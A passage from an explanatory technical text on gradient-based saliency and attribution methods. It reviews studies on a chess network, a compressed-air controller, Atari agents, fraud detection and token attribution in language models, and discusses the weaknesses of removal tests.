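| Previously free of opposing pieces | 29 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.30 |
| Own queens | 33 | 0.87 | 2.24 | +0.06 |
| South side of the board | 34 | 0.86 | 0.94 | −0.08 |
| Own king | 53 | 0.79 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
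| Possible attacks by opposing rooks | 104 | 0.51 | 0.47 | +0.20 |

The top two planes make sense because the stage determines whether the next action is a look or a move, and a capture is one of the few things a player learns for certain about the opponent. Ranking the planes by gradients of the loss gives the same top two in reverse order.

Averaging over squares hides some strong responses. The plane for the opponent's last capture marks at most one square. The marked square scores 6.51, but the unmarked squares score 2.82 and bring the plane's average down to 2.83. If we count only marked squares, the plane for Penumbra's own queens rises from 33rd place to 10th.

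The "South side" plane shows another limit. It outranks the plane that shows Penumbra's own king, even though it is one of ten planes that never change and only provide information about location on the board. Changing this plane would change the network's output, so its saliency is real, but a constant cannot explain why Penumbra chose different actions in different positions.

### Removing one plane at a time

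Removing planes with higher saliency tended to reduce accuracy more, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between saliency and the change in accuracy was −0.208 for loss gradients and −0.206 for policy gradients, so saliency accounted for about 4% of the variation. Removing one of the ten highest-ranked planes lowered accuracy by 0.06 points on average, while removing one of the ten lowest raised it by 0.01. Accuracy rose in 59 of the 104 retrainings.

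Clark suggests noise in training as one reason for the low correlation, and the constant planes show how large it is. The planes for the east and west sides carry the same information, since a square that is not on one side is on the other. Removing either should make no difference, but accuracy rose by 0.27 points without the east plane and did not change without the west plane. Removing the dark-square plane raised accuracy by 0.21 points, and removing the light-square plane raised it by 0.01. No removal changed accuracy by more than 0.31 points, so retraining once per plane provides little evidence for or against saliency.

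Clark's other explanation is that some planes nearly duplicate others, so a retrained network can use the copy. Retraining therefore tests whether the network could do without a plane, not whether the original network relied on it. The original network can hardly choose an action without information about whether to look or move, but retraining without the stage plane reduced performance by only 0.19 points, presumably because other planes reveal the stage. To test reliance, Clark could have kept the trained network and replaced one plane at a time with the same plane from another position.

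Clark still concludes that high-saliency planes are probably the most important and that low-saliency ones are candidates for removal. The retraining gives little support to the first conclusion. The second is fairly safe, since Penumbra's network could apparently do without almost any single plane.

### Large groups and small ones

All of Penumbra's planes have 64 squares, so none has an advantage from its size. Groups in other models often differ in size, and the ranking can then depend on how we combine scores, as it did for passages of text. Suppose one group has a single feature with a saliency of 0.9 and another has a hundred features with a saliency of 0.02 each.

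| Group | Sum | Mean | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A hundred features at 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Only the sum ranks the large group first. The same happens if we group Penumbra's planes. The scores of the ten constant planes add up to 8.16, more than twice the score of the stage plane, although their mean is only 0.82.

Which number is right depends on how the features vary. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between features $i$ and $j$, the variance of the output is approximately

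$$\sum_i g_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \rho_{ij}\, g_i g_j,$$

where $g_i$ is the signed gradient. When the features vary independently, the second sum is zero and the output's standard deviation is the Euclidean length, 0.2 for the large group. When all hundred rise and fall together and their gradients have the same sign, the standard deviation is 2.0, the plain sum.

Adding signed gradients is correct only for features that move together. Gradients of 0.6 and −0.6 add up to zero, which is right if the two features are always equal. If the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, they give the output a standard deviation of 0.85, even though the gradients still add up to zero.

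Near-duplicates are the opposite case. If a network reads two copies of one input whose total effect is 1, training may split that effect into 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. All three splits give the same predictions and the same signed sum, but their absolute values add up to 1, 1 and 5 respectively. Penumbra's stage plane probably works like 64 copies of one input, since a change of stage should flip every square at once. Its average absolute gradient is 3.14, so the estimated size of that change's effect could be anything from 0 to 201, depending on the signs of the 64 gradients.

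People can also choose groups that support the conclusion they prefer. Ten of Penumbra's planes describe the squares around a king and the opposing pieces that might attack from them. The three that mark possible knights, bishops and rooks on those squares have a mean saliency of 1.62, which would support a claim that Penumbra is especially sensitive to threats against its king, but the mean of all ten is 1.01. It is safer to fix the groups before computing the scores and to report how many features each one has.

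### Brief peaks and delayed effects

Averaging saliency over time can hide a feature that matters only briefly. A feature with a saliency of 1 at one step out of a hundred and 0 at the others averages 0.01, so it ranks below a feature with a saliency of 0.05 at every step.

| Feature | Mean | Root mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief peak | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Steady | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

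The mean ranks the steady feature first, while the other two rank the peak first. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, chose the root mean square. For a recurrent network observed over $T$ steps, they score feature $j$ by

$$\lambda_j \propto \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_{t,j}}\right)^2}$$

and rescale the scores to add up to 100. Squaring keeps positive and negative derivatives from cancelling. Their simulated data show why that matters. The output was $\cos(X_1) + \sin(X_2) + 2X_3 + X_4 + 0.01X_5$ plus noise, with each input drawn from a normal distribution around zero. The derivative with respect to $X_1$ is $-\sin(X_1)$, which averages to zero, so a signed average would make $X_1$ look irrelevant. Its root mean square is about 0.66. As expected, their network's score for $X_3$ was twice that for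 $X_4$, and $X_5$ scored almost nothing.

The formula for $\lambda_j$ uses only the derivative of each output with respect to the input at the same step. If rainfall affected a river only after five days, rainfall's score would be zero. Horel and colleagues have a second formula for the importance of each delay, but it averages over all features, so it would show that some feature matters after five days without identifying rainfall. We would need a score for every pair of feature and delay to see both.

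They also tested their scores on 30,000 credit card records with 23 features. They kept the roughly ten features that made up 90% of the total score and trained a smaller network on those alone. Over 30 runs, its average error was 18.47%, compared with 18.66% for the full network. Removing many low-scoring features at once is a more demanding test than Clark's removal of single planes. However, many of the features are overlapping records of past payments, so ten chosen at random might have done nearly as well. Both networks in these tests were fully connected, so the tests did not cover the formulas for recurrent networks.

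### A controller for compressed air

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) averaged over examples instead of time. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions, to control up to three air compressors for a tool factory. On one representative day, their controller used about 4% less energy than the installed controller.

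The network has at most nine inputs: the air pressure, one to five demand forecasts and the current output of each compressor. Bezold and colleagues ranked these inputs by averaging the absolute gradient of the policy with respect to each one over 800 randomly generated input states. Pressure ranked first in all four versions of the controller, followed by the first forecast.

Bezold and colleagues checked the ranking against SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes relative to a set of reference states. The two methods mostly agreed, although in one version SHAP ranked the output of one compressor above the first forecast and the gradients did not. Bezold's team calls the overall agreement "robust evidence" that pressure and forecasts govern the policy. But the team did not remove any inputs or retrain the network, and two methods can agree because they share a weakness.

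Both methods may handle several actions at once poorly. The SHAP scores add up an input's signed effects on all the compressors. If one compressor's current output mainly determines which machine does the work, it might raise one setting and lower another, and the two effects would cancel, as they can when we sum the outputs of the autocomplete network. The gradient scores would have the same problem if they were computed from the sum of the settings, which Bezold and colleagues don't specify. The low scores for the compressors may therefore show only that these inputs hardly affect the sum of the settings.

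The inputs' different scales may explain why pressure had a bigger lead in the gradient ranking than in the SHAP ranking. Normalised pressure ranged from about −0.3 to 0.3, while forecasts went up to about 1. Unlike a SHAP score, a gradient does not account for how far an input moves, as the example of grams and kilograms showed.

The 800 states could also miss sudden changes. When Bezold and colleagues raised the forecast while holding the pressures fixed, the three-compressor controllers responded in jumps. If a jump takes up 0.1% of an input's range, there is a 45% chance that none of 800 random states will fall on it, in which case the average will leave it out.

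The ranking was quite different after only five training iterations, when SHAP put a compressor's output first, ahead of pressure. Bezold and colleagues rightly warn against explaining a network that has not yet learned its task. The warning also applies to Clark's averages, which cover all of training and so include networks that could not yet play well.

### One scale for every frame

A saliency map drawn at every step also needs a brightness scale. Suppose two pixels have gradients of 0.01 and 0.005 at one step, and 1 and 0.5 at the next. If we divide each map by its own maximum, both steps show 1 and 0.5, and the hundredfold difference disappears. Dividing every map by the episode's maximum preserves the difference, but a single extreme value can then make everything else look black.

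In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to pick up a key, spend 30 seconds collecting apples, and then use the key to open a door for a reward. Their training method credits the early action with the later reward. To see whether the credit had gone to the key, they differentiated the agent's value prediction (its estimate of future reward) with respect to each pixel of the current image. They took the Euclidean length of each pixel's gradient over the three colour channels, blurred the result slightly, and divided it by the 97th percentile of all pixels at all steps. The brightest 3% of pixels therefore look the same, but the rest can be compared across the episode.

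The key stands out clearly in the two frames Hung and colleagues show. They conclude that the early value prediction was most sensitive to the key, which is a fair description of the gradient. Painting over the key and measuring how far the prediction fell would have tested how much the key contributed. A value map also does not show why the agent turned left or right, because that depends on the policy.

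Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared scaling each frame separately with using one scale for the whole video, on agents playing the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. Scaling each frame separately made the maps flicker. With a single scale, the transitions were smoother, and weak gradients helped reveal situations that the agent had seldom met in training.

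Their answer to the question in the title depends on the method. They found plain gradients too noisy for debugging. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave the best and most stable maps. Its scores at the input are still signed, so positive and negative scores could cancel if averaged over the several frames an agent reads at once.

The maps helped Rosynski and colleagues find real faults. One agent scored over 3,000 points despite two programming errors in the part of its network that estimates value. The errors weren't apparent from the score, but the gradients in that part were strong and chaotic. Another agent had no gradients from output to input, and its upper layers began to learn once they replaced its bidirectional layers with LSTMs. These cases are good reasons to look at gradients while building an agent, but weaker evidence that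 an agent relies on the highlighted pixels, because Rosynski and colleagues judged the maps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier argued that guided backpropagation partly redraws the image regardless of what the network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this for game-playing agents, citing visible differences between well and badly trained ones.

### Grouping that saves computation

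Grouping gradients makes them easier to read but does not reduce the number of backward passes. One backward pass through Penumbra's network gives all 6,656 derivatives of one output, whether or not we combine them into 104 planes. Grouping does reduce the work for a perturbation method, which would need 104 extra runs to change one plane at a time instead of 6,656 to change one input at a time.

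The saving is much larger for Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, because an exact calculation runs the model on every subset of the inputs. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) applied them to a recurrent network that detects bank fraud from a customer's transactions, logins and account changes. It left an event out by replacing the event's features with their averages in the training data. A sequence of $l$ events has $2^l$ subsets, so the median sequence, with about 139 events, had roughly $7 \times 10^{41}$ subsets.

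TimeSHAP therefore merges old events into one group. Starting from the most recent event, it tries each way of splitting the sequence into an old part and a recent part, and computes the Shapley value of the old part:

$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\text{old}) - f(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\text{both}) - f(\text{recent})\big].$$

Here $f$ is the fraud score when the model receives only the parts named. If the four scores, in the order of the formula, are 0.06, 0.05, 0.57 and 0.55, the old part is worth 0.015. This is below the chosen limit of 0.025, so TimeSHAP treats all the old events as one.

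With this limit, the median length fell from about 139 events to 14. Finding the split takes at most 278 model runs for a sequence of 139 events, and 14 events have only 16,384 subsets. Bento and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 runs per explanation, which was enough for an exact calculation in 58.3% of sequences, compared with 10% before grouping. For longer sequences, they sampled subsets at random. Grouping also made the scores more stable, but their standard deviation across repeated runs was still about as large as their mean.

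TimeSHAP's merging of old events has the same weakness that Jang and colleagues found in tests that remove many observations at once. Large but opposite effects can cancel, and TimeSHAP then merges the events even though each one matters.

On average, the most recent event accounted for 41% of the fraud score and earlier events for 59%. A method that scores only the current input would miss the contribution of earlier events. This may matter for the compressed-air controller, whose network includes an LSTM, because Bezold and colleagues scored only its current inputs.

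TimeSHAP also gave the customer's age a high score, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older customers more often. The audit supports the explanation, but other features that vary with age could produce the same disparity. Replacing only the age and running the model again would show how much of the disparity comes from age itself.

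## Gradient saliency for text generated by language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so each token needs its own explanation, computed through a network with billions of parameters. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one gradient per token is enough to find the words such a model relies on. In most cases, one gradient did about as well as integrated gradients, which used twenty per token. However, the test has weaknesses that make this result less reassuring.

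### One direction instead of the full Jacobian

A language model turns the text so far into a final hidden state $y$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and multiplies it by a table $W$ that has one row per token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits. For one input token with embedding $x_t$, the Jacobian is

$$J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t},$$

with one row for each number in $y$. Each row takes one backward pass, so the full table takes $d$ passes. In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, $d$ is 2,048. The same passes also give the tables for all the other input tokens, but that is still over 2,000 passes to explain one generated token.

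Liu and colleagues choose a direction $v$ in advance and ask only how far $y$ moves along it. The product $v^\top y$ is a single number, so one backward pass gives its derivatives with respect to every input token. The score is the L2 norm of these derivatives,

$$\text{influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2,$$

which is the largest first-order change along $v$ that a unit step in the token's embedding can produce. They propose three directions.

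| Score | Direction $v$ | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The target token's row of $W$ | That token's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction that changes the predicted distribution most | The whole distribution |
| Temperature Scope | The direction of $y$ itself | The model's confidence |

Semantic Scope is a new name for the norm of the logit gradient, which earlier sections covered. In one of the paper's examples, the logit of "liberal" was most sensitive to the word "Columbia", and the logit of "conservative" was most sensitive to "the South".

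Fisher Scope needs more explanation. We might try to differentiate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original prediction and a slightly changed one. But this divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so its slope there is always zero. Its curvature is not zero, and for changes in $y$ it equals

$$F = W^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W,$$

where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which this curvature is greatest. Finding it requires no extra run of the network because $F$ depends only on $p$ and $W$.

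With a vocabulary of two tokens, the formula reduces to

$$F = p_1p_2\,(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^\top,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the rows of $W$. The direction is then $w_1 - w_2$, and Fisher Scope ranks the input tokens exactly as the gradient of the logit difference does. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ leaves both $p$ and $F$ unchanged, so Fisher Scope also avoids the arbitrary shifts that can distort the gradient of a single logit.

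With a real vocabulary, one direction cannot account for all the curvature. In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, one direction accounted for about 37% of the total, and ten directions for about 65%. Using 256 directions required 256 backward passes but improved the results of the removal test only slightly.

Temperature Scope differentiates the length of $y$. If $y$ grows longer without changing direction, all the logits grow in proportion and the distribution becomes sharper. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top token a probability of 67%, and doubling them raises it to 87%. But confidence also depends on the direction of $y$, which Temperature Scope holds fixed. The length also can't vary much, because a normalisation layer produces $y$ by dividing its input vector by that vector's root mean square and then multiplying each dimension by a learned weight. If those weights were all equal, every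 $y$ would have the same length and Temperature Scope would be zero for every token.

Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for series of numbers. When LLaMA continued a chaotic series, its confidence was most sensitive to earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. They think this supports the idea that language models forecast by finding a similar pattern in the past and copying what followed. A more direct test would be to alter one of those stretches and check whether the forecast changes accordingly.

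### Removing tokens from six models

The main test ran six models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage chosen so that people need the wider context to guess it. In IWSLT2017, the prompt contains a German text and its English translation, and the model predicts the last word of the translation.

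For each passage, Liu and colleagues zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. They combined the three drops into one area. The table leaves out the minus signs, so higher numbers are better.

| Model and dataset | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Gradient norm | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
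|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, stories | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, stories | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
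| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B, stories | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

Removing tokens at random scored between 0.18 and 0.42. The plain gradient norm beat 20-point integrated gradients in seven of the twelve settings and came within 0.05 in two more. It lost clearly only on translation, with both Qwen models and the larger Gemma. The norm and gradient times input each won six settings, with the norm ahead in every LLaMA setting and behind in every Qwen setting. As with the planted tokens and the agreement tests, the better reduction depends on the model.

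Liu and colleagues then compared the best of their scores with the better of the two older methods, passage by passage. Their score was significantly better in ten settings. The translation result for the smaller Qwen was inconclusive, and integrated gradients was better by 0.145 on translation with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

This comparison counts the gradient norm as one of the new scores, so it does not show how much the new directions add to that classic method. In the table, the better of Fisher and Temperature Scope improved on the norm by only 0.01 to 0.03 with LLaMA, but by 0.14 to 0.21 with Qwen.

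The comparison also put the older methods at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues took the L2 norm of the products of gradient and input instead of summing them. The norm discards their signs, so a token that counted against the correct word could rank near the top. Keeping the signs might have helped integrated gradients here, as it did on the intensive care data.

Fisher and Temperature Scope did well without using the correct word, which surprised Liu and colleagues because the test measures that word's probability. They suggest that tokens which shift the whole distribution are also the ones that the model's likely predictions depend on. Another possibility is that removing these tokens damages the model's processing in general, and so lowers the probability of any sensible word. We could distinguish these explanations by also measuring the probability of a plausible alternative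 to the correct word. If removing the tokens made both words equally unlikely, those tokens would not explain why the model preferred one of them.

### What a zero does to the model

The drops are large enough that general damage is a serious possibility. The score is an area between 5% and 20% of tokens removed. If these shares enter the formula as fractions, the interval is 0.15 wide, so a score of 1.3 means that the log-probability fell by 8.7 on average, which makes the correct word almost 6,000 times less likely.

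A zero vector is not the embedding of any token, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with padding tokens instead. One of their scores then came first or tied for first in all twelve settings, and integrated gradients no longer led on the larger Gemma model. They had suggested that this lead might come from Gemma's mixture of short-range and long-range attention, but the zero vectors now seem at least as likely a cause.

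The choice of replacement also affected the smaller Gemma's results on stories. With zeros, the gradient norm scored 1.64, far ahead of integrated gradients at 0.69. With padding, the two scored 0.80 and 0.81, and random removal scored 0.63. Because the gap disappeared when the replacement changed, it is a poor basis for choosing between the two methods.

Attention sinks, early tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever their content, add to the problem. Their saliency can be high because the model depends on having some token in that position, whichever token it is. Liu and colleagues attribute high scores at the start of one of their number series to a sink. A removal test may even give a method a better score for choosing a sink, if erasing it disrupts the whole model. A simple precaution would be to leave the first few tokens out of both the ranking and the removal.

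Sinks affect integrated gradients even more. The path starts from all-zero embeddings, and near the start the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. Further along the path, words like "and" often had the highest scores. In the political example, early tokens had so much weight in the averaged result that they obscured "Columbia". The normalisation layers probably contribute to the large gradients near the start. Shrinking a vector to a twentieth of its length barely changes its normalised version, so a step of fixed size then changes that version about twenty times as much.

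### Holding the amount of text constant

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports another fault, this one in a gentler removal test that treats each token's score as a probability. One version of the test keeps each token with that probability and measures how well the prediction is preserved. The other removes each token with that probability and measures how much the prediction changes.

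A method that assigns higher scores overall therefore keeps more text in the first version of the test and removes more in the second. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, the plain gradient 21 and integrated gradients 18. Random scores then ranked above both methods for preserving the prediction, with 0.132 compared with 0.087 for the gradient and 0.089 for integrated gradients.

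Huang and Chan's remedy raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the words the same way, but the old test keeps an average of 1.5 words for the first method and 1.07 for the second. The second set of scores is the square of the first, so the new test treats the two methods alike. Huang and Chan repeat the new test for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

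They applied the new test to an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on five datasets. When the test kept high-scoring words, the plain gradient averaged 0.500 and 0.467 on the two models, integrated gradients 0.504 and 0.458, and random scores 0.427 and 0.365. So the extra gradients again helped very little. When the test removed those words, random scores beat the plain gradient on one of the models, by 0.499 to 0.490. Most methods were better than random only when $\pi$ was above about a half.

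The same paper introduces Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. In each attention layer, a token contributes a value vector multiplied by a weight. Grad-ELLM multiplies this contribution by the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the layer's output, sums the result over its dimensions, sets negative sums to zero, and combines the scores from several layers. It also uses flatter attention weights than usual, so that more tokens get a noticeable score.

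When the test removed high-scoring words, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520. But it led on the first model only because of BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. On the other four datasets, raw attention averaged 0.567 and Grad-ELLM 0.550. Huang and Chan also tried five numbers of layers and kept the best one for each dataset and model, using the same measures on which they then compared the methods. The evidence is therefore stronger for the new test than for Grad-ELLM.

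### The price of a thousand tokens

On one short example, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for a forward run and 0.027 seconds for a backward pass. The backward pass was fast partly because it skipped the derivatives for the model's weights, which only training needs. At that rate, the backward passes for a 1,000-token answer would take 27 seconds, or nine minutes with 20-point integrated gradients. If the software also reran the model for every output token and every point on the path, the forward runs would add 23 minutes.

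These totals are arithmetic, not measurements, and they are probably too low. Longer contexts cost more, and the context grows with every token.

Huang and Chan timed several methods using the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which generated a one-word verdict for each film review. The last column shows their figures multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Seconds per review | 1,000 tokens at that rate |
|---|---|---|
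| Raw attention | 0.31 | 5 minutes |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 5 minutes |
| Plain gradient | 0.63 | 11 minutes |
| Integrated gradients, 16 points | 6.45 | 1.8 hours |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 4.9 hours |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 12.6 hours |

ReAGent replaces words with suggestions from a second language model, and Value Zeroing zeroes one token's representation at a time. Both need many forward runs, so the plain gradient is faster. An analysis that takes ten minutes is acceptable for studying a single answer but not for checking every answer from a busy service.

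### Where the gradient stops

Even with unlimited computation, a saliency map for each generated token would miss part of the explanation. Suppose a prompt describes 17 boxes of 3 apples, and the model writes "17 × 3 = 51" and then "Answer: 51". The final "51" is probably most sensitive to the earlier "51", which the model only had to copy. The numbers in the prompt may have almost no saliency in the final token's map, although they determined the answer.

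The gradient stops at the first "51" because picking a token is a discrete choice. A tiny change to the embedding of "17" shifts the probabilities a little but almost never changes which token the model picks, so the next step looks up the same embedding of "51" as before. A backward pass from the final answer therefore stops at the generated tokens and can't go through the working to the prompt. It can still reach the prompt directly, because the model also reads the prompt when it writes the answer. This resembles the recurrence in which the first input permanently determined the output while its gradient vanished.

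Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, fill the gap by linking the separate explanations. Their method, CAGE, works in three steps:

1. Use any scoring method to score all earlier tokens, in the prompt and in the answer, for every generated token.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide each token's scores by their sum, so that they become shares.
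3. Pass the shares back through the generated tokens until all the influence has reached the prompt.

With made-up scores for the apple problem, the calculation looks like this.

| Token explained | "17" | "3" | "boxes" | First "51" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "51" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Final "51", direct shares | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Final "51", after passing back | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | – |

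The number 17 gets its direct share of 0.05 plus 0.8 × 0.6 through the first "51". In longer answers, influence can pass through many generated tokens. If $A$ is the table of shares, the total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because every step leads to an earlier token.

These products of shares are a convention and don't directly measure how much one token influenced another. Each generated token's shares sum to 1, whether it depended heavily on the context or hardly at all. If a word in the prompt affected only the grammar of an intermediate sentence, and the final answer used only a number from that sentence, CAGE would still attribute part of the answer to that word.

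Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scoring whole sentences with five methods that included integrated gradients but not the plain gradient. They compared it with the usual practice of adding up only the direct scores. On maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, CAGE covered the relevant sentences more evenly in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. Most of that gain came from methods that replace sentences. With integrated gradients, the coverage score rose from 0.551 to 0.635 on the smaller Llama model but fell from 0.160 to 0.151 on the larger one.

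CAGE also scored better in all 120 comparisons in a second test, which deleted prompt sentences in order of importance and measured how quickly the original output became unlikely. The average improvement was between 11% and 16%, depending on the dataset and model. In some cases, however, the scoring method mattered more than the graph. On multi-step questions with the larger Qwen, CAGE improved integrated gradients' score from 0.395 to 0.361 (lower is better), but replacing one sentence at a time scored 0.305 without CAGE and 0.230 with it. The test gives replacement an advantage because it blanks out sentences in the same way.

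To explain even the final token, CAGE needs scores for all the tokens before it. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 gradients instead of one, or 20,000 with 20-point integrated gradients. Replacement scales much better because one forward run with a changed sentence shows the effect on every later token. A prompt of 10 sentences and an answer of 20 need about 30 runs, so gradients are no longer faster for sentence-level graphs.

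The same gap appears between the turns of a conversation, where an assistant may summarise a document in one reply and never consult it for the next. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back turn by turn. On four models, it found 82–94% of the true sources, compared with 11–38% for methods that treated the conversation as a single text.

### Explaining the whole answer at once

We can avoid a separate pass for each token by differentiating the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. This takes one backward pass, however long the answer is. But opposite effects on different tokens can cancel, as in any sum of outputs, and tokens the model was almost sure of contribute very little to the gradient. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also takes the summed log-probability as its target, but scores each output token separately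 before adding the scores, so the compute it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the output span.

Other methods keep the single pass but change what it calculates. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, in the documentation of the LXT software library, shows that AttnLRP amounts to gradient times input with a modified backward pass. The library keeps the ordinary derivatives of linear layers but replaces those of the activation function, attention and normalisation.

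For an activation function $f$ with input $x$, AttnLRP replaces the derivative with $f(x)/x$, the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point $(x, f(x))$. Many language models use SiLU, which multiplies $x$ by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with $x$. At $x = -1.28$, SiLU is at its lowest point and its derivative is zero, so an ordinary backward pass passes no gradient back through that unit. The ratio $f(x)/x$ at that point is 0.22.

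Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, use the same kind of slope but measure it between two real runs of the model. In one run the prompt is intact, and in the other a special end-of-text token replaces the words to be explained. The answer stays fixed in both. If a unit's input changed from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and its output from $h_0$ to $h_1$, the backward pass uses

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

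in place of the derivative at $a_1$. When two quantities multiply each other, as weights and values do in attention, DeltaTrace divides their joint effect equally. If a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 2, their product rises by 1.0. The value gets the average weight times its change, 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the weight gets 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

The resulting scores are signed and add up exactly to the difference in log-probability between the two runs. In the recurrence with the lasting first input, integrated gradients missed the jump even with 1,000 points. Slopes between two runs give the correct 0.995 because each slope spans the whole jump.

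DeltaTrace takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the entire answer. Liang and colleagues tested it on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, deleting words in order of importance. It had the best score of seven methods on ten tasks. On maths problems, where a lower score is better, it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace, another 2026 method for long answers, and 0.368 for AttnLRP. FlashTrace scored better on the three tasks that required the model to look up several keys at once. A deletion test suits DeltaTrace because DeltaTrace's scores divide up the effect of a deletion.

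Explaining the whole answer recovers only part of the influence that passes through sampled tokens. In the apple problem, the score for the whole answer includes the first "51", so the numbers in the prompt receive attribution for making it likely. But the result does not show how much they mattered for the final answer. If we apply DeltaTrace to the final "51" alone, the first one stays in place in both runs, so the influence that passed through it is missed. Deleting "17" and letting the model write a new answer would include that influence, but the two texts may differ in many other ways.

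All the gradient methods in this section need the model's weights. Huang and Chan call this a limitation of Grad-ELLM, which works on open models such as Llama and Mistral. People who can use a model only through a company's interface can't compute its gradients, but they can still change the prompt and compare the answers, or the probabilities if the interface provides them.
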